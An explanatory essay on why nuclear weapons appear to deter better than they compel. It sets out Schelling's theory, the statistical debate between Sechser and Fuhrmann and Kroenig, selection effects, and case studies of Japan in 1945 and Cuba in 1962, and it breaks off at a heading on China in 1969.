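# Why destructive weapons deter better than they compel

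## What it means to deter and to compel

Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from doing something they have not yet done. Compellence uses a threat to make someone do something, stop doing something or give something up. A government that tells its neighbour "do not cross this border, or we will attack you" is trying to deter, while one that says "leave that province, or we will attack you" is trying to compel. Both are forms of coercion, which *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) defines broadly as the use of threats, open or implied, to motivate someone to act. In both cases, whoever makes the threat would prefer never to carry it out.

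The distinction matters most for nuclear weapons. Since 1945, nuclear-armed states have rarely won concessions by threatening to use these weapons, but having them seems to have protected those states from conquest and large-scale attack. Scholars disagree about how wide this gap is and what causes it. Much of their vocabulary comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who published *Arms and Influence* in 1966.

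### Taking and threatening

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, separates two uses of armed force. A state can use brute force to take what it wants. For example, a strong enough army can march into a province and drive out the garrison without anyone's consent. A state can also use force to hurt people and destroy what they value, but this yields nothing directly. A state that shells its neighbour's capital gains the province only if the neighbour gives it up to stop the shelling, or to keep it from starting. Schelling called the capacity to inflict such harm the power to hurt, and he regarded it as bargaining power.

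Two armies cannot both overcome each other, but two states may well be able to ruin each other. Brute force succeeds when a state uses it, while the power to hurt succeeds best in reserve, because the target gives way to avoid harm that is still to come. An army can expel, seize or kill by force alone, but a treaty needs the enemy's agreement, which the threat of harm can obtain. Schelling illustrates this with unarmed combat, where a blow will disable a man, but making him walk to jail takes a painful hold that eases as long as he keeps walking.

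Such a bargain works only if the target knows what the threatener wants and would rather give it than suffer the harm. The target must also believe that the harm will not come if it complies. This promise is called the assurance, and every threat contains one. For example, a government that expects the shelling to continue whatever it does has no reason to hand over a province.

Often only the purpose distinguishes coercion from brute force. In Schelling's example, hunting down the Comanches and exterminating them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, although the victims might have seen little difference. Professionals also confuse the two. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, describes an unpublished draft of a US joint doctrine publication that used "compellence" for what Schelling had called brute force.

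### How the two kinds of threat differ in practice

Schelling coined the word "compellence", though he was not fond of it. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, he explains that "coercion" already covered deterrence and that the adjective from "compulsion" is "compulsive", which means something else. He then lists the differences between deterrent and compellent threats.

Most of the differences between deterrence and compellence follow from who has to act first. To enforce "do not cross this border", a government can lay a minefield, station troops and wait for the neighbour to decide whether anything happens. Waiting will not enforce "leave that province", because the neighbour's garrison can wait too. The threatener has to start something, such as a blockade or a bombing campaign. Schelling compared this with two cars. A driver who parks across the road leaves the other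 driver to decide whether to collide. To make the parked car move, the other driver has to go so fast that he can no longer stop and only the parked driver can avert the crash. For this reason compellence often requires harm that continues *until* the target acts, whereas deterrence promises harm *if* the target acts. The side inflicting continuing harm has to be able to tolerate it. A deterrent threat can be out of all proportion to the border it protects, because nobody ever carries it out if it works.

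A threat to respond if a neighbour crosses the border needs no deadline, because it is carried out only if the neighbour crosses. A demand that the neighbour leave a province does need one, and without it the demand is "only a posture", as Schelling put it. The deadline is hard to choose because it must give the army enough time to physically withdraw, but not so much that it can ignore the demand.

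Deterrent demands are also often clearer than compellent ones. A demand not to cross a border refers to a line that both sides can find, and the mines or troops that make the threat credible also mark that line. (A threat is credible to the extent that the target believes the threatener would carry it out if the target refused.) A demand to leave a province may not specify whether the police must go as well as the army, or how far back the garrison must withdraw. Schelling contrasted the Western garrison in Berlin, whose purpose nobody could misunderstand, with an imagined Western march to relieve Budapest during the Hungarian uprising of 1956. That march might have begun as a demand about one city and become a demand for all of Hungary, and perhaps for more after that.

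The assurance in a compellent threat is vague in the same way. A deterrent threat includes a promise not to attack if the neighbour stays behind the border, and each day that the neighbour stays there and nobody shoots confirms it. A compellent threat includes a promise that if the neighbour leaves this province, the threatener will not come back next month for another. Schelling thought that a state could hardly demonstrate this in advance, except by a long record of keeping its word.

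Compliance is also easier to see when a threat compels than when it deters. A state that withdraws its troops after an ultimatum has visibly given in, but a state that never invades its neighbour can say that it never meant to, and it may be telling the truth. The Soviet Union, for example, did not have to concede that NATO, the Western military alliance, had kept it out of Western Europe. The difference also affects research. Ohnishi points out in *Compellence and Nuclear Weapons* that scholars can observe a target changing its behaviour, but struggle to explain why an attack did not happen.

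Schelling called his last item connectedness. Troops at the border physically tie the response to the crossing, but a compellent threat often has no such tie. If the Soviet Union had wanted Pan American Airways to stop flying to Berlin, it could in principle have harassed the airline's flights over the Pacific, but the airline would have had good reason to wonder whether the harassment would end when the Berlin flights did.

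Schelling relied on reasoning and examples rather than a count of cases, and he warned against overstating the contrast. Deterrent threats can be vague, as the American commitment to defend the Chinese Nationalist-held island of Quemoy was in the 1950s. A blockade can compel while the blockader simply waits. A demand to stop something already under way, such as an occupation or a series of overflights, is much like compellence even when the threatener calls it deterrence. Once two armies are fighting over a province, the difference may disappear.

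### Which status quo? The missiles in Cuba

The distinction between deterring and compelling depends on the status quo, meaning who holds what when the threat is made. The parties to a dispute often disagree about what the status quo is, and the 1962 crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba is hard to classify as one or the other.

In September 1962, US President John F. Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. This deterrent threat failed. On 22 October, with the launch sites under construction, Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" that would turn back ships carrying offensive weapons, and called on the Soviet Union to withdraw the missiles already there (Kennedy, *Cuban Missile Crisis Address*, 1962).

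Kennedy's baseline was Cuba without missiles. In the speech he called their arrival a "deliberately provocative and unjustified change in the status quo", which made his demand a defence of the existing order. But the missiles were already there by 22 October, so he was asking the Soviet Union to undo something it had done. Schelling read the crisis this second way. In his account, the missiles could simply stay in place, the next overt act was up to the president, and deterrence had given way to "the more complicated business of compellence". Kennedy took both steps in his private message to Moscow that day, *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*. He first recalled his earlier warning, which was meant to deter, and then wrote that the threat must "be removed", which was meant to compel.

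The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, started from yet another baseline, the right of two sovereign states to conduct their relations without asking Washington. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 24, 1962*, Khrushchev (1962) called the quarantine an ultimatum and accused Kennedy of wishing to "compel us to renounce the rights that every sovereign state enjoys".

The same demand was therefore deterrent if the baseline was Cuba before the missiles arrived, and compellent if it was Cuba with the missiles in place. Kennedy's measures combined deterrence and compellence. For ships still at sea, the quarantine amounted to "do not cross this border", while for the missiles ashore, the message was "leave that province". He also threatened full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba, which was purely deterrent under either baseline.

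The distinction is useful even when people disagree about the baseline. Whoever was in the right in October 1962, the Soviet Union had to publicly dismantle its missiles and ship them home. The burdens on Schelling's list depend on facts like these, not on who was right. But a researcher who wants to count cases needs a rule for deciding which facts matter, and Sechser (2011) supplies one in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*.

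His dataset holds 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded a material change to the status quo from another and threatened military force if it refused. Demands are classified by the physical situation at the time they are made, without judging who the rightful owner is. The demand over Cuba therefore qualifies. The dataset leaves out a threat that China made in 1950, when its premier, Zhou Enlai, told Washington to keep its army south of the 38th parallel, the line dividing Korea. That threat was deterrent because American troops were still south of the line, although Washington had already approved an advance.

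Sechser adopted the material rule because of an earlier dispute. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein had objected to a dataset that classified American threats against China in the 1950s as deterrent. They argued that Beijing saw those threats as attempts to force it to accept Taiwan's separation. Under the material rule, the threats are deterrent because China could comply by doing nothing.

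This keeps the dataset consistent but excludes seizures that come before demands. In 1996, for example, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet, called Imia in Greek and Kardak in Turkish, and warning each other off. The dataset leaves these incidents out because the seizures came first. In this kind of seizure, called a fait accompli, one side takes something at once and leaves the other to decide whether to fight to get it back. A state that seized a province overnight and then used nuclear threats to keep its former owner from retaking it would also be missing from the dataset, even though it had gained territory.

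Sechser's coding otherwise stays close to Schelling. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out. Sechser records this as a failed threat followed by successful brute force, even though the Americans got what they had demanded. Unlike Schelling, he does not require a deadline, because governments seldom set explicit ones and prefer to keep their options open.

The dataset also covers military force of every kind. A nuclear-armed state can make a compellent threat with conventional forces alone, as the nuclear powers in NATO did against Serbia in 1998 and 1999. A *nuclear* compellent threat is a narrower category, in which the state indicates, openly or by signals, that the force would be nuclear. Evidence about one category does not necessarily apply to the other.

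### Threats to punish and threats to take or block

Threats also differ in what the threatener intends to do if the target refuses. Strategists distinguish punishment, which harms people and things that the target values, from denial, which settles the matter physically by seizing what is in dispute or blocking the target from seizing it. *Standoffs*, the next chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, draws the same contrast between causing someone so much pain that he gives in and pushing him out of the way.

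| Demand | Threat to punish | Threat to take or block |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not cross this border" | "or we will destroy your cities" | "our army will stop you" |
| "Leave that province" | "or we will destroy your cities" | "or our army will drive you out" |

Nuclear weapons are suited mainly to punishment. Schelling observed that in earlier wars, an army usually had to defeat the opposing army before it could inflict its worst harm on the people behind it. With nuclear weapons, a state can devastate a country whose army is still intact. He described a hundred million Soviet deaths as "awesome as pure damage" but useless for stopping a Soviet attack. The prospect of such destruction can prevent an attack only by persuading the attacker not to begin.

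The effect of a threat then depends largely on what the target can do in return. A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which makes attacking it "potentially suicidal", as Ohnishi puts it. A nuclear monopoly exists when only one of two adversaries has nuclear weapons.

Ohnishi describes the target as weighing how severe the harm would be and how likely the threatener is to inflict it against what the target would lose by complying. By this calculation, provinces should be easy to win. Suppose a nuclear attack would do a country a thousand times as much harm as losing one province. If the country trusts the assurance that it will be spared if it complies, it should give up the province whenever the chance that the threatener would carry out the attack is above one in a thousand.

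Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, concluded that nuclear weapons, whatever their value for deterrence, do not appear to help states compel. The threat to destroy cities is the same whether a state demands that its adversary stay behind the border or hand over a province. Why, then, would a threat terrible enough to stop an attack fail to win a province?

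## How often nuclear-armed states win concessions

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear-armed states win concessions more often than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied more than two hundred compellent threats and found that those from nuclear-armed states succeeded no more often than the rest. Researchers who studied international crises in general found that states with nuclear weapons, or with more of them than their opponent, tended to win more often. The disagreement is partly about which events to count and partly about what can be inferred from a success rate when governments choose which demands to make and which to resist.

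### The record of compellent threats

Sechser's dataset contains 210 threats. Because states sometimes threaten jointly, these yield 242 pairs of a challenger (the state making the demand) and a target. About fifty of the challengers had nuclear weapons at the time. The dataset excludes demands between states already at war. *Standoffs* counts a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily meets every demand and the challenger does not have to use force.

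Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for challengers without nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed challengers facing a target without nuclear weapons, where their arsenals might be expected to help most, succeeded only 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for all other challengers.

These raw rates could mislead if nuclear-armed states tend to make different kinds of threat from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann used a statistical model to control for the conventional military balance, the two states' history of conflict, whether the dispute was over territory or leadership, and whether the challenger mobilised or displayed its forces. With these factors held constant, the estimated chance of success falls from 41 percent for a challenger without nuclear weapons to 29 percent for one with them.

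States can win concessions without making threats, so besides counting threats, Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book covers 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, whether or not anyone made an explicit demand. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, Perkovich's 2017 review of the book, reports that nuclear-armed states won territorial concessions at almost the same rate as other states. Of 23 military confrontations in seven disputes after 1945, 70 percent ended without major territorial gains.

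| Measure | With nuclear weapons | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Threats that succeeded, challengers with a nuclear monopoly against all others | 16% | 33% |
| Estimated chance of success, other factors constant | 29% | 41% |
| The same, against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Territorial disputes that brought concessions | 35% | 36% |

None of the rows shows any sign that nuclear weapons make threats more effective, but the figures do not establish that they make threats less effective either. The twelve-point fall in the model is not statistically significant, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The raw gaps in the first two rows are less likely to be due to chance, but they do not account for other differences between the states. Sechser and Fuhrmann also counted warheads, compared the two sides' arsenals, dropped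 the threats made before 1945, and relaxed the definition of success to allow partial compliance and fighting that killed fewer than a hundred people on the target's side, and they still found no advantage.

They also found little sign that nuclear weapons make challengers bolder. Nuclear-armed challengers mobilised or displayed their forces in 78 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for other challengers. The gap should have been wider if nuclear weapons worked through brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first.

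There are only ten nuclear successes, and they come from seven crises. Perkovich notes that the withdrawal of Serb heavy artillery from Sarajevo in 1994 accounts for three of them, because the United States, Britain and France all made the demand. According to *Standoffs*, the main results hardly change when each joint threat is counted as having only one challenger. But the challenger made even an implicit nuclear threat in only two of the seven crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962.

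### Larger arsenals and crisis victories

The opposing results come from the long-established International Crisis Behavior dataset. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal used it in 2009 to study 79 pairs of states in 36 crises, with at least one nuclear-armed state in each pair. According to Downes and Glaser's summary in *Compelling with the Bomb*, a nuclear-armed state was more likely to prevail against a state without nuclear weapons, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them.

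In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states from 20 crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. He argues that the state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear exchange, so it can run a greater risk of one, which helps it outlast its opponent.

Kroenig's article and Sechser and Fuhrmann's appeared in the same issue of *International Organization*, and the three later argued about them on the blog *Duck of Minerva*. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that the side with more weapons had won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, no better than a coin flip. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013), Kroenig replied that many crises have no winner, and that states with the larger arsenal achieved their goals 53 percent of the time, compared with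 15 percent for states with the smaller one. Sechser and Fuhrmann's own table of the 20 crises supports Kroenig on the arithmetic, with ten wins for the larger arsenal, two for the smaller and eight for neither.

A harder problem is that the crisis dataset counts some outcomes as victories even though no one conceded to a threat. *Standoffs* cites an analysis that found no coercive threat in roughly 85 percent of the dataset's observations. One of Kroenig's American victories is the Congo crisis of 1964, in which US aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. Moscow denounced the operation but conceded nothing, and Washington had made no demand of it. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, in which China did not attack Taiwan. Sechser and Fuhrmann regard that as at most a success for deterrence. The dataset also treats the 1991 Gulf War as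 an American victory, whereas Sechser records the threat that preceded it as a failure.

Kroenig argued that deterrence and compellence are hard to tell apart, even in a case as closely studied as the Cuban missile crisis. He therefore thought it better to examine every serious confrontation between nuclear-armed states than to discard cases that a researcher had labelled deterrence. This broader approach is a reasonable way to find out who tends to come out ahead in crises, but it cannot show whether nuclear weapons win concessions, because a state that merely keeps what it already has can count as a winner.

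Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, also objected that Kroenig had enlarged his sample by entering the same event twice. The Cuban crisis, for example, appears once as a victory for the United States and once as a defeat for the Soviet Union. They compared this to an exit poll that counts each voter twice, once for one candidate and once against the other. Kroenig answered that researchers normally treat each participant separately because both sides may achieve their goals, or neither may. He added that the pattern holds when each crisis is counted once. In 55 percent of the 20 crises, at least one state with the larger arsenal achieved its basic goals, while a state with the smaller arsenal did so in 20 percent.

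Researchers also disagree about how to count allies' weapons. Kroenig compares arsenals two states at a time. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union got its way against a Western alliance whose leading member had far more nuclear weapons. In a pairwise comparison, however, the Soviet Union has more weapons than Britain and more than France, and according to Sechser and Fuhrmann, a case against nuclear superiority becomes four observations in its favour. When they added allied arsenals together, the effect of superiority disappeared. Kroenig thought that adding them made no sense either, since Britain and France acted against American wishes at Suez in 1956. He had instead removed every state with a nuclear-armed protector, and his main result held. The outcome therefore depends partly on how a researcher treats alliances, and no single rule suits both Berlin and Suez.

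Kroenig also criticized the threat dataset, calling its results "bizarre" because neither conventional strength nor the stakes reliably predicted which threats succeeded. In some versions of the model, weaker states did better. The only factor that consistently mattered was whether the challenger made a show of force. Kroenig took this as a sign that something was wrong with the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that modern theories of crisis bargaining predict exactly this pattern, and that researchers should judge a dataset by how it was collected, not by whether its results are surprising. Coding decisions still leave room for doubt. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of the 2017 book, Beardsley questioned whether some findings depend on arbitrary choices, such as which state to label the challenger, and gave Cuba as an example.

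Later work has narrowed the claim that larger arsenals give states an advantage. *Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev) revisits the dispute between the two 2013 articles, and its title emphasizes an arsenal's ability to survive an attack over its relative size. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (Fanlo and Sukin, 2023) accounts for how unequal the two sides' arsenals were. It finds that superiority was associated with victory when the arsenals were similar in size, but gave no advantage when one was far larger.

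Fanlo and Sukin explain this by looking at which lopsided crises occur. A state with very few weapons risks annihilation in a nuclear war, so it will normally give in before a crisis begins unless giving in also threatens its existence. A superior state in such a crisis therefore faces an opponent that has its existence at stake and will accept a higher risk of war than the superior state will. Their title implies that superiority is a disadvantage, and the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) also raises the possibility that it may be a handicap. However, Fanlo and Sukin used Kroenig's crises, and Downes and Glaser point out that few of these involve a nuclear compellent threat.

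The debate continues because it affects decisions about how many weapons to build. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that the case for superiority is theoretically incoherent and relies on a selective reading of history.

### What selection can hide

Fanlo and Sukin's explanation describes a selection effect, a distortion that arises because we observe only the crises that both sides chose to enter and stay in. The political scientist James Fearon set out the general argument in the 1990s. A government that wants its neighbour's province can serve as an example.

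Before a state threatens a neighbour over a province, both governments can see roughly how strong the other is, whether it has nuclear weapons and how much it seems to care about the province. A neighbour that is weak, or that does not much want the province, may hand it over quietly or avoid the quarrel. A neighbour that refuses probably cares more than its circumstances suggested, or believes that the challenger cares less. The same sorting happens at each step towards war. By the time the challenger issues an ultimatum, the neighbours that its strength would frighten have mostly dropped out, so its strength no longer predicts who will back down. New information, such as a costly mobilisation that shows the challenger is more determined than it looked, can still change minds.

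Invented figures show how badly this could distort the record. Suppose 100 states are in dispute with nuclear-armed challengers, and 60 concede before any threat. The other 40 resist and receive a threat, and 8 of them then give in. Another 100 states are in dispute with challengers that have no nuclear weapons. Only 25 concede early, and 24 of the 75 that receive a threat give in. A dataset of threats would show a success rate of 20 percent for nuclear-armed challengers and 32 percent for the others, the same rates as in Sechser's. Yet the nuclear-armed challengers would have won 68 disputes and the others 49.

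Selection can also work in the other direction, because a challenger that expects a determined refusal may never make the threat. Downes and Glaser note that observed threats would then succeed more often than threats in general would.

Another difficulty is that challengers choose how much to demand. Suppose two challengers each claim a district of 100 villages from a different neighbour. Everyone knows that the stronger challenger would take 70 villages in a war and the weaker one 20. For half of all neighbours, the suffering of war is as bad as losing 2 more villages, and for the other half, 10 more. The challengers cannot tell which kind they face. For either challenger, the harm from fighting a war is as bad as losing 4 villages.

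The stronger challenger is sure to get 72 villages if it demands them, because even the tougher kind of neighbour would do no better by fighting. It can also demand 80, which half of neighbours would accept. If the neighbour refuses, the challenger fights and takes 70, but suffers losses in the war. The larger demand brings an average of 75 villages, or 73 after subtracting those losses, which is better than the guaranteed 72. The weaker challenger faces the same choice on a smaller scale and also does better by taking the risk.

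| | Stronger challenger | Weaker challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Villages it would take in a war | 70 | 20 |
| Demand that every neighbour would accept | 72 | 22 |
| Demand that half of neighbours would accept | 80 | 30 |
| Success rate of the larger demand | 50% | 50% |
| Average number of villages gained | 75 | 25 |

Both challengers succeed half the time, although one gains three times as much land as the other. A weak state that feared war more would demand only 22 villages and succeed every time, but its success rate would result from its caution and would not measure its power.

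This reasoning helps Sechser and Fuhrmann against Kroenig, since it explains why conventional strength might not predict success in their data. But it also weakens their own conclusion. If armies can give a state leverage without raising its success rate, nuclear weapons can too, because a nuclear-armed state might ask for more.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether selection could explain their result, since nuclear-armed states might have taken on harder disputes. Territory or leadership was at issue in 51 percent of nuclear-armed challengers' demands, compared with 72 percent of other challengers' demands. Some nuclear-armed challengers failed even when the target had little to lose. North Korea in 1968, Cambodia in 1975 and Iran in 1979 all refused American demands to release captured ships or hostages, though releasing them would have meant little material loss. Sechser and Fuhrmann also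 examined high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately and found no consistent nuclear advantage in either. Finally, they used a model that jointly estimates how likely a threat is to occur and how likely it is to succeed. The result did not change significantly after this adjustment for the factors that bring states into crises.

These tests make it unlikely that nuclear-armed states fail because they pick the most serious quarrels. However, the tests do not measure how much a state demanded. A demand for one village and a demand for a whole province both count as territorial, so the tests would miss a nuclear-armed state that used its leverage to demand the province. The joint model also lacks data on unrecorded concessions, so it has to estimate what happened outside the dataset from measured factors and assumptions about the rest. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge that settling the matter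 definitively would require an experiment that assigned nuclear weapons at random and held everything else constant.

There are other reasons to doubt that many quiet concessions are missing from the data. The territorial disputes include cases without an explicit demand, and nuclear-armed states were no more likely to win concessions in those disputes, although the rate of concessions is again weak evidence of their size. Downes and Glaser argue that anyone would notice a concession large enough to be worth a nuclear threat, and they know of no examples. A target also has good reason to wait for a threat before conceding, because the threat may never come and the target can usually still give in if it does.

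### Ten nuclear threats since 1945

Nearly all of this evidence concerns states that *have* nuclear weapons, whether or not they threatened to use them. Sechser and Fuhrmann included every compellent threat by a nuclear-armed state to test the common belief that the weapons give a state leverage in any crisis, even when nobody mentions them. By Downes and Glaser's count, only 6 of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed challengers in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data (12 percent) involved a nuclear threat. The share was about 6 percent in Beardsley and Asal's data and 17 percent in Kroenig's.

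The working paper *Compelling with the Bomb*, by Downes and Glaser, lists only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, in nine cases. It excludes nuclear threats meant to deter and signals meant to draw in an ally. The Soviet Union made five of the threats, the United States four and India one. Downes and Glaser consider two of the ten so vague or so poorly executed that they barely qualify.

Downes and Glaser judge that three of the ten cases plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in August 1945, the American demand over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Of these three, Sechser's dataset counts only Cuba as a success. It leaves out Japan because the two countries were already at war. It counts the Soviet demand that China return to border talks as a failure because China agreed only after some minor fighting. Sechser and Fuhrmann nonetheless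 call that threat "apparently successful" in their case study. The dataset also counts the Soviet demands on Britain and France at Suez as two successes, because both countries withdrew. Downes and Glaser count Suez as a failure, since most historians attribute the withdrawal to American economic pressure.

Downes and Glaser (2026) begin their explanation of the mixed results with selection, or how states come to be in a nuclear crisis. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, published in *Security Studies* in June 2026, they argue that both sides of the debate have neglected this process. They distinguish crises that the target chose to stay in, knowing that a nuclear threat might come, from those in which the threat came as a surprise.

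Fearon's argument applies when the target could see the threat coming. States with less at stake have already dropped out, and those that remain are fairly evenly matched. The outcome should then depend on signals sent during the crisis, and neither the nuclear balance nor the importance of the issue should predict the winner. Downes and Glaser put six threats in this group: the two Soviet demands over Berlin, both Soviet threats to China, the American alert over Vietnam in 1969 and the Indian threat to Pakistan in 2001–02. One of the six succeeded.

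A target surprised by a threat has no chance to avoid the confrontation beforehand. Japan did not know the atomic bomb existed. Khrushchev thought he could install the missiles in Cuba before the Americans found them, so he gave little weight to the nuclear balance in deciding to send them. A surprised target has to take the challenger's arsenal into account all at once, and a large nuclear advantage should make it more likely to concede. Of the four surprise threats, those to Japan and over Cuba succeeded, while those to Britain and France in 1956 and to Egypt in 1973 failed. Downes and Glaser treat the two failures somewhat differently, because the challenger entered each conflict late and the target had never chosen to confront it. They also place Cuba partly in the other group, since the two sides kept signalling to each other for days.

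The theory explains why a nuclear advantage could matter in some crises and have no visible effect in others, but ten threats are far too few to test it. Two of the four threats in the surprise group succeeded, compared with one of the other six. If the three successes were distributed at random among the ten threats, at least two would fall in the surprise group one time in three. Downes and Glaser also say that only one case followed the full path of repeated escalation that their argument about signals describes.

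The overall success rate of 30 percent is no more certain. If the ten threats were independent and equally likely to succeed, the data would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. But they were not independent, since two came from the same dispute with China and two concerned Berlin. Reclassifying a single threat would also change the rate by ten percentage points. These cases therefore cannot establish whether nuclear threats work more or less often than conventional ones.

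The ten cases show that governments have very rarely used nuclear threats to compel, and that most of these threats failed. The cases disprove the claim that nuclear threats never compel only if the threat caused the concession in at least one of the three apparent successes. In those three cases, Japan surrendered after the Soviet Union had also attacked it, Kennedy gave Khrushchev something in return for removing the missiles, and China agreed to talk but yielded no ground.

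## The nuclear demands made since 1945, case by case

The table lists the ten nuclear compellent threats from 1945 to 2002 that Downes and Glaser identify. They code both the demand and the nuclear threat as explicit in only three: the American threat to Japan, the Soviet threat over Suez, and the second Soviet threat to China. In the other seven, the target had to infer the threat, and sometimes the demand, from weapons tests, alerts, missile movements or guarded wording.

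| Date | Threatener and target | Demand | Nuclear signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | United States to Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Bombing of Hiroshima and a warning of more to come | Surrendered |
| November 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Stop the attack on Egypt | Letters alluding to a rocket attack | Stopped, under American economic pressure |
| 1958 | Soviet Union to the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Nuclear tests, missiles in East Germany | Stayed |
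| 1961 | Soviet Union to the Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Nuclear tests | Stayed |
| October 1962 | United States to Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Raised nuclear alert | Removed them in return for concessions |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Return to border talks | Practice raids on mock nuclear sites | Refused |
| August 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Return to border talks | Enquiries abroad about a nuclear strike | Agreed in October |
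| October 1969 | United States to Soviet Union and North Vietnam | Settle the Vietnam War | Secret nuclear alert | Did nothing |
| October 1973 | United States to Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Note about a superpower clash | Complied, probably for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop backing militants, hand over 20 suspects | Missile movements and a missile test | Made brief, superficial concessions |

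Korea is the best-known case missing from the list. President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later said that nuclear threats had made China accept terms in 1953. According to Downes and Glaser, the evidence does not support any of the accounts of how Washington delivered those threats. They also leave out President Harry Truman's statement in November 1950 that the United States was considering nuclear weapons in Korea, because he attached no demand to it and hastily retracted it. The list also excludes the deterrent threats that the United States and North Korea exchanged in 2017, and the signals that Israel sent Washington in 1973 and Pakistan sent it in 1990.

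### Japan in 1945

On 26 July 1945, the Allies called on Japan in the Potsdam Declaration to surrender unconditionally or face "prompt and utter destruction". They did not say how they would destroy the country, and Japan's leaders, who did not yet know about the atomic bomb, could reasonably have expected more of the firebombing their cities were already suffering. On 6 August, an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima and killed at least 70,000 people in the initial blast. Truman then warned that if Japan still refused, it could expect "a rain of ruin from the air". A second bomb killed another 35,000 people in Nagasaki on 9 August. Japan accepted the Allied terms on 15 August.

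Japan's leaders had little reason to doubt this threat, since the United States had just carried out part of it. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, whom Downes and Glaser cite, found that by the day after Hiroshima most of the cabinet knew many more bombs might follow. Other circumstances made the threat easy to believe. The United States had been fighting Japan for three and a half years, and its alternative was a costly invasion. Japan could not retaliate in kind, and no norm against using nuclear weapons existed yet.

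The rival explanation for the surrender is the Soviet Union's entry into the war. Soviet forces invaded Manchuria on the same day as the Nagasaki bombing. Until then, Japan had hoped that Moscow would stay neutral and help it negotiate better terms. The invasion ended that hope and opened a new front against an army that was already losing. Historians disagree about whether the invasion or the bombing of Hiroshima mattered more, because the two came three days apart and the government surrendered within a week of the invasion.

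Believing the threat was not enough to make Japan's government surrender. The cabinet stayed divided after both bombs and the Soviet attack, until Emperor Hirohito intervened. He had no authority to force his ministers to accept the Allied terms, but they did so out of deference. Explaining the surrender therefore largely means explaining why he intervened, and his own statements suggest different reasons. His public broadcast on 15 August mentioned the enemy's new bomb, but his message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet entry into the war and not the bomb.

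Downes and Glaser think that the bombings played at least a significant role in Hirohito's decision, though it may be impossible to establish which factor mattered most to him. That is reasonable, but the bombs might not have been enough without the Soviet invasion. The Allies had also softened their demand slightly on 11 August by telling Japan that the emperor would be subject to an Allied commander, implying that he would keep his throne.

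### Cuba in 1962

Kennedy told the Soviet Union plainly to remove its missiles from Cuba, but he never said that he would use nuclear weapons if it refused. The nuclear part of the threat came from the alert level of American forces, which rose to DEFCON 3 during Kennedy's speech on 22 October and to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level, on the night of 24 October. The United States also blockaded Cuba and prepared to attack it with conventional forces.

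Khrushchev was defiant at first. By the morning of 25 October, according to the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, he was convinced he could not keep the missiles in Cuba without going to war. He decided to offer to withdraw them if the United States promised not to invade the island. But Downes and Glaser point out that news of the move to DEFCON 2 had not yet reached Moscow. Khrushchev made up his mind because he thought the Americans were about to invade Cuba and that a conventional war there would inevitably turn nuclear.

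The alert may still have affected Khrushchev's terms, because he asked for less when he expected an invasion sooner. After news of DEFCON 2 arrived, he sent a letter that asked only for the promise not to invade. When the attack did not come, he concluded he could ask for more, and in a second letter he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy agreed to most of those terms. He publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He was under pressure too, because he believed that attacking Cuba would lead to a nuclear war, and that the damage to the United States would far outweigh anything at stake on the island. Downes and Glaser think the fear of such a war compelled both leaders to make concessions. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that the American threat worked but say the victory was not clear-cut.

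There is good evidence that fear of nuclear war moved Khrushchev, but much weaker evidence that he gave in because the United States had more nuclear weapons. The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba that could have attacked the missile sites, so it is hard to tell how much Kennedy's nuclear weapons, the expected invasion and his offers in return each contributed to the result.

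### China in 1969

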